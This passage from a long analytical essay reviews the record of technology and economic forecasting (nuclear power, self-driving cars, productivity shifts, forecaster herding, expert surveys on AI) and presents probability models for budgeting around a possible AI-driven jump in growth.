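The other failed assumption was about costs. Estimates from the 1960s put the cost of a reactor at about $290 per kilowatt in 1979 dollars, and estimates from 1973 and 1974 put it at about $680, but the actual cost was about $2,225. Forecasts of nuclear power had depended on the forecaster's optimism and the date of the forecast, according to an article in the International Atomic Energy Agency's bulletin (IAEA). Early buyers had little chance to notice that reactors cost more than estimated, because Westinghouse and General Electric sold some plants at fixed prices and absorbed the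 losses. AI developers that sell subscriptions below cost could mislead forecasters in a similar way, since demand at a subsidised price is a poor guide to demand at a price that covers the computing.

### Self-driving cars

In August 2016 Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals working in a commercial ride service by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. In 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company developing their self-driving system. Tesla didn't begin a robotaxi service until June 2025, when it started a small one in Austin with an employee in each car.

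Companies based these dates on their own development plans and announced them while competing for investors and engineers. The cars could already handle ordinary driving well enough for impressive demonstrations, but the companies underestimated how long it would take to make them safe in rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The cars couldn't carry passengers without a driver until they could handle those situations too.

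Self-driving cars arrived, but later than expected. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 and later expanded to other cities, but its fleet was still in the low thousands in 2025. Whether such a delay makes a forecast wrong depends on how far ahead the planner is looking. BLS did well to leave self-driving trucks out of its ten-year employment projections, but someone considering a 40-year driving career in 2016 had good reason to take the technology seriously.

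### Assumption drag

In *Forecasting* (1978), the political scientist William Ascher examined fifty years of American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He called forecasters' habit of keeping a core assumption after evidence has shown it to be outdated "assumption drag". A core assumption is a belief about how the world works, such as that energy use follows GDP, and forecasters usually choose it before they choose a model.

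The revisions of 1975 show roughly how slowly forecasters adjusted. After the embargo, Dupree cut his forecast of energy use in 2000 from 201 to 172 EJ, which removed 30 percent of the eventual error. ERDA's cut in the nuclear forecast, from 850 to 625 GW, also removed 30 percent. Both knew that conditions had changed, and both kept most of the old growth. Nobody knew in 1975 whether oil would stay expensive, so it is easy to judge them too harshly in hindsight. But gradual revision is right only when the news is gradual, and the embargo had broken the relationship behind the original forecasts.

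Ascher concluded that core assumptions matter more for accuracy than technique does. If a core assumption is wrong, a more sophisticated model produces a more detailed forecast that is still wrong. Craig and colleagues describe a study of future energy supply on which the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute in Austria, spent several years and millions of dollars. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar, then reproduced its results almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of the study's key inputs. Craig and colleagues also cite a review of utility forecasts from 1972 to 1982, which found that econometric models did no better than simple extrapolation and judgement.

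In a more recent test, Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) compared several institutions' forecasts of German GDP with the assumptions behind them. More than 75 percent of the squared errors in GDP moved together with squared errors in the assumptions. But setting every assumption to its true value would have reduced the typical error by about a quarter, from 1.52 to 1.13 percentage points. This test corrects only the inputs, while Ascher's core assumptions also include the structure of the model.

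For AI, his finding suggests that having the right exposure, adoption and savings figures matters more than whether a budget office uses an elaborate model or a page of arithmetic. This fits well with the tenfold gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's, which used the same formula. A model that covers more industries can't narrow that gap if it uses exposure scores from 2023.

### Larger samples

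Authors choose spectacular failures because they make better stories than a forecast that was 10 percent too low, so a reader who knows only those stories will think forecasters are worse than they are. A proper test has to score a complete set of forecasts by the same rule.

In 2002, Richard Albright checked a list of 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had published in 1967 as "very likely" by the end of the century. A panel judged whether each had arrived in time. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications had come true, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Kahn and Wiener were therefore overconfident overall but good on computing, where costs fell steadily for decades. The panel had some room to be generous, because it had to decide what a vaguely worded innovation would have looked like.

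A 2013 study by Shannon Fye and colleagues scored a broader collection of technology forecasts and tested nine characteristics that might explain their accuracy. Only method and time horizon made a significant difference, with quantitative methods and shorter horizons producing more accurate forecasts. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were about as likely to give a date that was too early as one that was too late, although the phone and self-driving examples each suggest a bias in one direction.

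This seems to contradict Ascher on technique, but the difference in accuracy may partly reflect which technologies were being forecast. Forecasters can use quantitative methods only where someone has measured a trend, and technologies with well-measured trends are probably easier to forecast. So the study doesn't show that fitting a curve to a poorly understood technology would improve the forecast.

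The fullest evidence on solar power comes from a study of all the *World Energy Outlooks* from 1993 to 2022. pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports that even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar growth, but that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. Total demand changes slowly because most of it comes from equipment already in use, and for years solar was too small to affect it. An institution may similarly forecast GDP or total employment well while badly misjudging AI, so a good record on those totals is no reason to trust its AI forecasts.

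A forecast of a total can also be right by luck. A 1963 study by the research group Resources for the Future predicted American energy use in 1980 almost exactly, because growth was faster than projected before the 1973 oil embargo and slower afterwards. Its medium projection for 2000 was 37 percent too high.

Craig and colleagues discuss dozens of energy forecasts from the 1970s, nearly all of them too high, but these amount to far fewer independent cases because the same oil shocks caused most of the errors. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that only one forecast came close, the "soft path" of the energy analyst Amory Lovins, which was meant to show that a future powered by renewables was possible. Lovins got the level of energy use in 2000 nearly right but predicted that it would be falling, when it was rising. In a survey of energy experts, those who favoured growth and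 nuclear power gave his analysis the lowest possible grade, while those who favoured conservation gave it an A minus, so expert opinion at the time was a poor guide to which forecast to believe.

### How far the cases bear on AI

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, give reasons for caution about forecasting AI from whichever past case it seems to resemble. They argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society rest largely on beliefs about history that evidence can't settle, including how far back to look for patterns and whether technological progress naturally accelerates. People who expect acceleration will naturally compare AI to phones and solar panels, while those who expect obstacles will think of reactors.

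Forecasts based on exponential growth and forecasts based on S-curves can both go wrong. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and predicted that progress would become a vertical line by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of exponential forecasts, fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 percent. Adoption in the United States is now about 92 percent and still rising. Modis had said his figure was only notional, but it is similarly hard to tell where AI adoption will level off by fitting a curve to it. California's energy commission avoided this problem when forecasting air conditioning because it could count the homes that didn't yet have it.

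Fisher and Severini make a conceptual argument and don't score forecasts, so their paper can't show that history is useless as a guide. Their criticism is strongest against claims about the whole course of technology over a century or more. It applies much less to a forecast of how many firms will use AI in 2030, which people can check against surveys along the way. Craig and colleagues similarly argue that a model deserves high confidence only if the structure of what it describes stays constant over time, as satellite orbits do. They say long-range energy models don't meet this condition because people invent new technologies and change how they behave.

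Different parts of AI resemble different past cases. An AI subscription is like a mobile phone in that it is cheap and the customer doesn't have to build anything, so planners risk underestimating its spread. A data centre, like a nuclear reactor, needs land, power and several billion dollars before it earns anything. An AI agent that signs contracts or moves money is closer to a driverless car, because impressive average performance isn't enough if rare mistakes do serious harm. Planners can use each case for the part of AI it fits, although with so few cases, these categories might be a product of hindsight.

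Surveys of AI experts don't avoid the problem. Fisher and Severini point out that people who believe AGI is an important subject are more likely to answer questions about when it will arrive, and that only 31 percent of those invited responded to one influential set of surveys. They also note that belief can affect the outcome. If governments and companies think AGI is inevitable, they will race to build it first, much as utilities ordered reactors because they all expected demand to double.

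None of the earlier technologies could help to invent its own successor. Phones and solar panels improved because engineers worked on them, and Fisher and Severini cite research suggesting that the productivity of such work has been halving about every 13 years. If that continues, steady progress will require more and more researchers, and the earlier cases will remain a reasonable guide. But if AI takes over much of the research, the number of human researchers will no longer determine how fast technology improves, and no past case shows how wrong a forecast based on past growth would then be.

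## Why forecasting bodies are slow to recognise a change

Official forecasters usually need several years to accept that a trend has changed. CBO's *Economic Forecasting Record* (2023) describes three shifts in American labour productivity that the agency and other forecasters missed. Output per hour grew by 2.8 percent a year in the 25 years before 1974, about 1.5 percent until the mid-1990s, more than 3 percent for nearly a decade from 1997, and 1.4 percent between 2006 and 2022. Forecasters overestimated economic growth in the late 1970s and underestimated it in the late 1990s, so they were slow to recognise changes rather than pessimistic.

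Some of the delay is unavoidable because a new trend looks much like ordinary noise for its first few years. But forecasting procedures also smooth out change, and forecasters have reason to fear being wrong alone more than being wrong with everyone else.

### Telling a new trend from noise

In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) examined how quickly economists noticed the 1990s acceleration in productivity growth by collecting the long-run forecasts published at the time.

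| Start of year | CBO | CEA | Survey of private forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1.2 percent | 1.2 percent | 1.4 percent |
| 1998 | 1.5 percent | 1.3 percent | 1.5 percent |
| 1999 | 1.8 percent | 1.3 percent | 1.7 percent |
| 2000 | 2.3 percent | 2.0 percent | 2.4 percent |
| 2001 | 2.7 percent | 2.3 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 2002 | 2.2 percent | 2.1 percent | 2.2 percent |
| 2004 | 2.2 percent | 2.1 percent | 2.6 percent |

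The CEA raised its estimate by only a tenth of a point in the first two years of the boom. The private forecasters were most optimistic in 2004, two years before productivity growth fell to 1.4 percent. The CEA was just as slow to recognise the slowdown of the 1970s, cutting its estimate from 2.8 percent in 1970 to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979.

The standard deviation of annual productivity growth is roughly 1.5 percentage points, about as large as these shifts. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so a 1.5-point shift takes four years to stand out by two standard errors, even to someone who knows when it began. By the same arithmetic, an AI effect as large as the OBR's upper estimate of 0.8 points a year would take about 14 years to stand out, and CBO's 0.1 points would take about 900. National productivity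 figures therefore can't confirm or refute CBO's addition for AI, and forecasters need evidence from firms and industries instead.

Economists often estimate a trend with a Kalman filter, a method for separating a slowly changing quantity from noise. In the version that Edge and colleagues use, it reduces to one line:

*new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)*

The weight λ is larger when the trend shifts a lot compared with the yearly noise. They set it at 0.115 for annual data. Suppose the trend jumps from 1.2 to 3 percent and stays there. The estimate rises to 1.4 percent after one year, 2.0 percent after five and 2.5 percent after ten. With λ at 0.22, the highest value they consider, the estimate reaches 2.5 percent after five years, but it also reacts about twice as strongly to every unusual year.

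This rule closely matches what forecasters published in both decades, so noise alone could explain most of their delay. The match doesn't show that they chose the best weight. Estimates of λ are so uncertain that one study's 90 percent confidence interval included zero, which would mean never updating. Economists also had to work with figures that were later revised, which added to the difficulty, especially in the late 1990s.

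### Britain's missing recovery

The OBR made the opposite mistake for most of the 2010s. According to its *Forecast evaluation report 2017* (2017), the OBR kept forecasting that productivity growth would return towards its historical average, but growth kept falling short. Productivity grew by 2.1 percent a year before the financial crisis but by only 0.2 percent a year over the five years to 2017. In March 2017 the OBR still expected trend growth to reach 1.8 percent in 2021.

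The OBR kept forecasting a recovery in productivity while its explanation for the weakness changed. At first it thought firms were hoarding labour until demand returned, which became hard to believe once they started hiring. Then it put more weight on damaged banks failing to move money to better firms, but productivity stayed weak after the banks recovered. Later it expected rising wages to push firms to economise on labour. Each explanation was reasonable at the time, but the sequence looks like assumption drag. Noisy data also misled people. Productivity rose by 1.5 percent during 2016 and then weakened again, so a forecaster who reacted quickly to that year's growth would have been wrong.

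The OBR eventually cut its medium-term assumption for productivity growth from about 2.2 percent to 1.25 percent over ten years, according to its *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025). In November 2025 it made the further cut described earlier. In its *Forecast evaluation report* (2023), the OBR acknowledges that it has generally tended to overestimate GDP growth and underestimate government borrowing.

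The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) attributes much of the recent error to unforeseen shocks such as the pandemic and the 2022 rise in energy prices. The OBR describes its central forecast as the middle of the possible outcomes and also as conditional on no shocks occurring. Both descriptions can be true only if good and bad shocks balance. If the bad ones are larger, a forecast that leaves shocks out will be too high on average, and the OBR should lower it even though it can't foresee any particular shock. Not all the errors have been overestimates, however, as the March 2024 forecast underestimated growth.

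Recent British data are especially hard to interpret. IPPR's *Navigating in the fog* (2025) cites a provisional official estimate that output per hour fell by 0.8 percent over the year to the second quarter of 2025. After correcting for errors in measuring labour, Thwaites and Christensen put productivity growth in that quarter at 1.6 percent. The gap between the two figures is larger than the OBR's long-term growth assumption.

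### Does AI explain the American rise?

American productivity grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022. Optimists see the faster growth as an early effect of new technology. In July 2026 Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, offered another explanation in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He argues that firms kept more workers than they needed through 2020 and 2021 and have since let that surplus shrink, which raises output per hour without any new technology.

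He first notes that output has grown at about its old pace, while growth in labour input has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3 percent to about 5 percent a year. Growth in capital has also slowed, which is odd if firms are investing heavily in labour-saving technology. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder, shows total factor productivity growing by just 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026.

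Luck then compares industries on six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries' growth in hours slowed after 2022, or which industries had faster productivity growth through 2024. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept did predict the slowdown in hours, even in regressions that included the AI measures.

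The best reply draws on *The Productivity J-Curve*, by the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. Firms that adopt a major technology spend heavily on retraining staff, organising data and redesigning work, and national accounts mostly don't count this as investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms build these assets and too high once the assets raise output. On this view, a forecaster should expect weak capital growth and near-zero TFP growth early in an AI boom. Luck allows for this when he says the capital figures are hard to reconcile with a boom unless intangible capital is being badly mismeasured. But if firms are still building these assets, AI is lowering measured productivity, so the J-curve can't also explain why it has risen.

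A second reply to Luck is that his industry productivity data end in 2024, when only about 6 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau they used AI in producing goods or services. The data wouldn't show an effect that began in 2025, which limits what he can conclude about 2026. But such low adoption also makes AI an unlikely cause of an acceleration that began in 2022. The inputs that Korinek and colleagues use imply that AI had raised TFP by about 0.3 percent by mid-2026, whereas the extra productivity growth since 2022 adds up to more than 3 percent. Luck is therefore probably right about most of the rise so far, but his evidence is of little use for predicting the next few years.

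Time should help to settle this, because firms can release surplus workers only once. If hiring recovers and productivity still grows by more than 2 percent a year, labour hoarding will become as hard to defend as an explanation in the United States as it did in Britain.

Luck overstates what the dispute means for the federal budget. He warns of up to $2.2 trillion in extra borrowing if the acceleration proves temporary, using CBO's rule that a change of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth changes the ten-year deficit by about $300 billion. That sum corresponds to about 0.7 points of growth a year. But CBO adds only 0.1 points for AI, and its long-term assumption of 1.4 percent productivity growth is close to the pre-pandemic average, so most of the recent acceleration doesn't appear to be in the long-term forecast.

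### Procedures that smooth forecasts

Noise explains only part of the delay, because some forecasting methods respond slowly whatever the data show. If growth rises permanently by one percentage point, a 20-year average like the Australian Treasury's rises by only 0.05 points a year and takes ten years to reflect half of the change. A forecast that assumes growth will return to its average adjusts even more slowly when that average comes from a period that has ended. Chadha (2023), in *The Missing Link*, attributes the OBR's errors largely to this assumption, which he calls a "statistical quirk", and says the OBR should have analysed the causes of weak productivity instead.

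The OBR partly corrected this by setting its forecast roughly halfway between the rates of productivity growth before and since the financial crisis, which limits the worst possible error. But if productivity growth has two distinct regimes, neither would produce growth at the midpoint rate.

In 2015 the economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko published a test of whether forecasters adjust too slowly. It uses many past forecasts to estimate

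*outcome − forecast = a + b × latest revision*

If forecasters made full use of their information, b would be zero, because nothing they already knew could predict their error. It is positive if they revised their forecasts too little and negative if they revised them too much. Suppose a is zero, b is 0.5 and a growth forecast rises from 1.0 to 1.4 percent. The expected remaining error is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points, so 1.6 percent would be a better forecast. This test defines the error as the outcome minus the forecast, but CBO subtracts the outcome from the forecast, so anyone applying the test to CBO's published errors has to reverse their signs. For example, CBO recorded an error of −0.4 points when it forecast growth of 2.2 percent for 2017 and 2018 and the economy grew by 2.6 percent.

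Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that b was about 1.2 for professional forecasters' average forecast of American inflation. This means that when forecasters revised their predictions, the average moved a little less than half as far as it should have.

But an average forecast can be slow to respond to news even when no individual forecaster is. Suppose news justifies raising a forecast by 1 point, but only half the forecasters see it, and they raise theirs by 1.2 points. The average rises by only 0.6 points, even though everyone who responded raised their forecast too much. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues found this pattern in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), where individual forecasters mostly overreacted to news while the consensus underreacted. A budget office is a single forecaster, so a planner has to judge whether it is slow from its own record, not from the consensus.

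CBO's productivity estimates look slow to adjust between 1997 and 2001, when it revised them upward four times in a row. A single episode is weak evidence, though, because even the best possible filter produces a run of revisions in the same direction after a rare large shift. The correction would also have been too small when CBO raised its estimate from 1.2 to 1.5 percent in 1998. A b of 1.2 would have suggested about 1.9 percent, more than a point below what followed. The test can't be used on a forecast that isn't revised, such as the Australian Treasury's 1.2 percent.

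### The record on recessions

Recessions provide many more cases to study than shifts in productivity do. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. The consensus of private economists had predicted only five of 153 recessions by April of the year before the recession. Official forecasts were almost identical.

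The failure to predict recessions a year ahead is less damning than it sounds, because recessions occurred in only about one in ten of the years studied. A central forecast shows a recession only when the forecaster thinks one is more likely than not, and the evidence a year ahead is rarely that strong. It is harder to excuse forecasters for badly underestimating how weak growth would be until the year was nearly over, even though they realised it would be weaker than usual.

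CBO gives three reasons for its errors around recessions. Outside events such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait often trigger recessions, their depth depends partly on how governments and central banks respond, and recoveries since the early 1990s have been slower than earlier ones. The slower recoveries were a lasting change, which forecasters recognised slowly, after repeatedly expecting the faster rebounds of the past.

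### Being wrong in company

CBO (2002) observed that forecasters tend to err together when major economic trends shift. This is partly because they deliberately use one another's forecasts. In an earlier evaluation, CBO said that it examines other forecasts when it makes its own and that its forecast may influence others. Pooling information this way normally improves accuracy, but it also makes forecasts that are partly copied from one another look like independent confirmation.

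Scharfstein and Stein showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) why people who care about their reputations might ignore their own evidence. Observers blame a shared mistake on bad luck but take a lone mistake as a sign of poor judgement. Suppose a forecaster loses 10 units of reputation for a lone error and 3 for a shared one, and gains nothing extra for being right alone. A forecaster who is 60 percent sure that growth has risen expects to lose 1.8 units by staying with the consensus and 4 by leaving it. Leaving makes sense only above about 77 percent confidence.

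Forecasters sometimes seem to have career reasons to stay close to the consensus. Hong, Kubik and Solomon found in 2000 that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after bold forecasts that missed. But herding is hard to prove from similar forecasts alone, since people with the same data and methods will reach similar answers anyway. Some forecasters also have an incentive to stand out, because an unusual prediction attracts attention and possibly clients.

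British forecasters have sometimes herded and sometimes disagreed. Most of them shared the OBR's optimism about productivity after 2010, according to Chadha. In 2024, however, the OBR expected GDP to grow by 1.9 percent in 2025, while the Bank of England expected 0.6 percent, as reported in City AM's *UK economy nearly a third smaller thanks to ‘catastrophically bad’ productivity slowdown* (2024). GDP grew by about 1.4 percent, which was closer to the OBR's forecast.

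Official bodies can also face pressure over how a revision would affect the budget. In 2025 IPPR, a British think tank, argued that cutting the OBR's productivity forecast would be premature because the evidence was not conclusive and the cut would force damaging tax rises or spending cuts. An upward revision for AI would instead let ministers spend more. A budget office that made one too early would appear to have helped them, so the safest course is to wait until other forecasters revise theirs first.

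### Why established companies misjudge new technologies

Established companies often miss a change even though they have more direct information about technology than budget offices do. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), the business scholar Clayton Christensen blamed their attention to their best customers. His main case was computer disk drives. Companies that made large drives for mainframes asked their customers about smaller drives, and the customers didn't want them because they held less data. New firms sold the smaller drives to makers of smaller computers, improved them, and eventually took the mainframe market too. The established firms' sales forecasts were accurate for the customers they asked, but the new demand came from other buyers.

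The historian Jill Lepore objected in 2014 that Christensen had chosen cases that suited him and that some of the supposedly defeated firms had done well for years afterwards. King and Baatartogtokh (2015) asked experts on 77 of his examples whether each fitted the main parts of the theory, and only 9 percent fitted every part. Christensen predicted in 2007 that the iPhone would have limited success. His theory is therefore more useful as a reason to look beyond present customers than as a way of predicting which firms will fail.

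*Architectural Innovation* (1990), by Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark, argues that companies miss new ways of arranging a product's parts because their departments, routine questions and lines of communication reflect the old product. Henderson and Clark studied makers of the machines that align patterns on silicon chips. In several generations of these machines, the leading firm had every component it needed but failed to see that the parts now had to work together differently. Engineers at one leader, Kasper, examined a rival machine from Canon and dismissed it as a copy of their own.

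This evidence comes from one small industry, and a change of this kind is much easier to recognise afterwards than at the time. Mary Tripsas's 1997 history of typesetting machines shows that established firms can survive a technology they were slow to master if they own something newcomers lack, which in typesetting was often a library of typefaces.

The two accounts suggest different errors in a company's AI forecast. A software company that surveys its current customers may miss demand from people who could never afford custom software. A law firm may measure how much faster AI drafts each document and overlook a rival that sells legal advice in a different way. Task-by-task estimates can make the second error too, because they start from the way work is organised now.

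### How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Expert panels have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would pass tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction methods, ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. In 2025 it published scores for the questions whose answers were known by then. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that occurred, and experts had given 24.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent.

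An earlier contest had a similar result. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score an AI system would achieve a year later on a set of competition mathematics problems. Forecasters expected about 13 percent, but the best system scored 50 percent.

These cases are few and not independent, since the same advances in language models drove most of the results. In the same Forecasting Research Institute tournament, both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, which depend on building expensive plants, so the institute's record does not show that experts underestimate all technology. The AI questions were all about capability. They give a planner some reason to expect AI to pass tests sooner than a panel predicts, but no reason to shorten the estimated delay before firms use it.

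## Probability models that allow for a discontinuity

A forecaster who suspects that growth might jump, but can't say when, can give the jump a probability in the forecast. This requires estimating both how likely AI is to reach a certain capability and how the economy would respond if it did. Most surveys collect only the combined result, so a forecast of 2.5 percent growth could come from someone who doubts the technology will arrive or from someone who thinks it will arrive and change little. Conditional forecasts separate the two estimates by giving the growth expected if AI reaches that capability.

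### Growth if AI advances quickly

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast the American economy overall, gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030, and then forecast the economy under each scenario:

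- **Slow:** AI assists people. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

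The scenarios describe AI's capability rather than its deployment. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, and the instructions reminded respondents that regulation or social norms could still delay its use.

In the survey summarized in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists on average gave the slow scenario a 39 percent probability, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent, and the public gave it 18 percent. AI specialists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62 percent, almost the same as the economists' 61 percent.

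| Median forecast of GDP growth a year | Overall, 2030 | If rapid, 2030 | Overall, 2050 | If rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI specialists | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| Public | 2.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent |

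The economists' forecasts for the separate scenarios are consistent with their overall forecast of 2.5 percent. Their medians for 2030 were 2.0 percent under slow progress and 2.6 percent under moderate progress. Weighting all three scenarios by their probabilities gives 0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or about 2.5 percent.

The 2050 columns, which cover 2045 to 2049, are better evidence than the 2030 columns of what respondents expect from highly capable AI. The 2030 figures are averages for 2025 to 2029, and most of those years could pass before AI reached the rapid scenario's capabilities.

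Karger and colleagues compared the overall forecast with nine official and private forecasts. Even the overall forecast, at 2.5 percent, is higher than eight of them, which range from 1.9 to 2.1 percent. Under rapid progress, the economists' forecasts imply an American economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than their overall forecasts do. That change would be big but not unprecedented, since growth exceeded 3.5 percent a year over the decade to 2001. No group's median came close to 30 percent.

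Economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion to explain why such capable AI would add only about one percentage point to growth. They also mentioned shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Some thought rapid progress could reduce GDP by causing unrest or leading many people to stop working.

The sample limits how far these results represent the economics profession. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger, more often European and less widely published than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Reweighting for experience and region hardly changed the results, but it can't correct for other differences between economists willing to spend eight hours forecasting AI and those who aren't. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that displaying historical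 data prominently in the survey may have pulled answers towards past growth rates.

### The disagreement that remains

Economists disagree more about economic growth when they assume rapid AI progress than when they forecast overall. The middle half of their best guesses for 2030 runs from 2.0 to 3.0 percent overall and from 2.9 to 4.5 percent under rapid progress. Individual economists are also very unsure. For 2050, the median economist's 80 percent range under rapid progress is 1 to 7 percent a year. Growth of 1 percent would be lower than today's, while 7 percent would double the economy in about ten years.

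Karger and colleagues divided the variance in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 into four parts:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7 percent |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1 percent |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9 percent |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3 percent |

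By this measure, economists disagree roughly fifty times as much about AI's economic effects as about its progress. The economist Tom Cunningham had instead argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI and growth mainly disagree about how good AI will become.

Part of this result comes from the method. Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios for the calculation, so disagreement about which of the two is more likely counts as disagreement about economics. Correcting this would probably not change the conclusion, because growth differs by only 0.6 percentage points between the two scenarios. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability between 17 and 60 percent, and moving from one end of that range to the other changes expected growth by about a quarter of a percentage point.

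A more serious problem is that Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10 percent to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the variance. The cap is sensible for measuring ordinary disagreement, but it removes the outcomes that would matter most in a study of discontinuities. The "rapid" scenario also covers everything from AI slightly better than people to AI far beyond them, so two economists who both assume rapid progress may be picturing different systems. Karger and colleagues think this range had little effect, because respondents who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work than in robotics.

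If the result is right, evidence on how much output rises when firms adopt AI would resolve more of this disagreement than better forecasts of AI test scores, which would resolve very little of it.

### Mixing two futures in one forecast

A mixture forecast combines a forecast for each possible future, weighted by its probability. If p is the probability of a jump in growth,

*chance of an outcome = (1 − p) × its chance without the jump + p × its chance with the jump*

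Suppose a treasury expects growth of 1.8 percent a year, which would raise GDP by about 20 percent over ten years. It also sees a 15 percent chance that growth will jump to 6 percent after year five. If the jump happens, GDP would rise by about 46 percent over the ten years, because 1.018⁵ × 1.06⁵ = 1.46. The median forecast is still 20 percent, because the jump is unlikely, so readers who see only the median would not learn that a jump is possible. The mean forecast is higher, at 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × 46, or about 24 percent.

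A published range can also leave out the jump. Official forecasters often show an 80 percent range, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. With a 15 percent chance of a jump and no other uncertainty, the top of that range is 46 percent. If the chance is 8 percent, the top falls to 20 percent and the range no longer includes the jump. A bell curve with the right mean and spread doesn't solve this, because it gives a high probability to a rise of about 30 percent, which the treasury doesn't expect with or without the jump.

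Which number a planner needs depends on the cost of each kind of error. For a grid planner who builds a fixed amount of capacity, the cheapest choice on average is the percentile given by

*cost of a unit of shortage / (cost of a unit of shortage + cost of a unit of surplus)*

If a shortage costs four times as much as a surplus, the planner should build for the 80th percentile of demand. With a 15 percent chance of a jump in demand, that percentile is still within the ordinary forecast. If a shortage costs six times as much, the planner should build for the 86th percentile, which assumes the jump happens. A small change in either the costs or the probability can therefore change whether the planner should build for the jump, which is a problem when both are rough guesses.

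The size of the jump can matter as much as its probability. The economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, and under their growth forecasts this scenario raises mean GDP in 2030 by only about 0.7 percent. If a planner gave the same 14 percent chance to the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which AI raises GDP by 32 percent, the mean would rise by about 4.5 percent. The planner would have to justify using that probability, since it comes from a survey about a different scenario.

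### A constant yearly chance of change

The treasury in the example assumed that a jump could come only after year five. A more flexible model gives it the same chance every year. If that chance is h,

*chance of a jump within n years = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ*

If a jump has a 3 percent chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within ten years is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 percent. This is less than 30 percent because the jump can happen only once.

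| Yearly chance | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent | 33 percent |
| 3 percent | 14 percent | 26 percent | 70 percent |
| 10 percent | 41 percent | 65 percent | 99 percent |

A small yearly chance of a jump in growth matters much more in long projections. Suppose GDP grows 1.8 percent a year until the jump and 6 percent a year afterwards, with a 3 percent chance of the jump each year. Over ten years, median total growth is still 20 percent, while the mean rises to 28 percent. Over 40 years, the jump is more likely than not, so median GDP roughly quadruples, whereas steady growth of 1.8 percent would only double it. A jump is more likely than not within 40 years if the yearly chance is above about 1.7 percent, compared with about 6.7 percent for ten years. The Australian Treasury and the OBR, which publish projections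 for 40 and 50 years, therefore have more reason than CBO to state what chance they assume.

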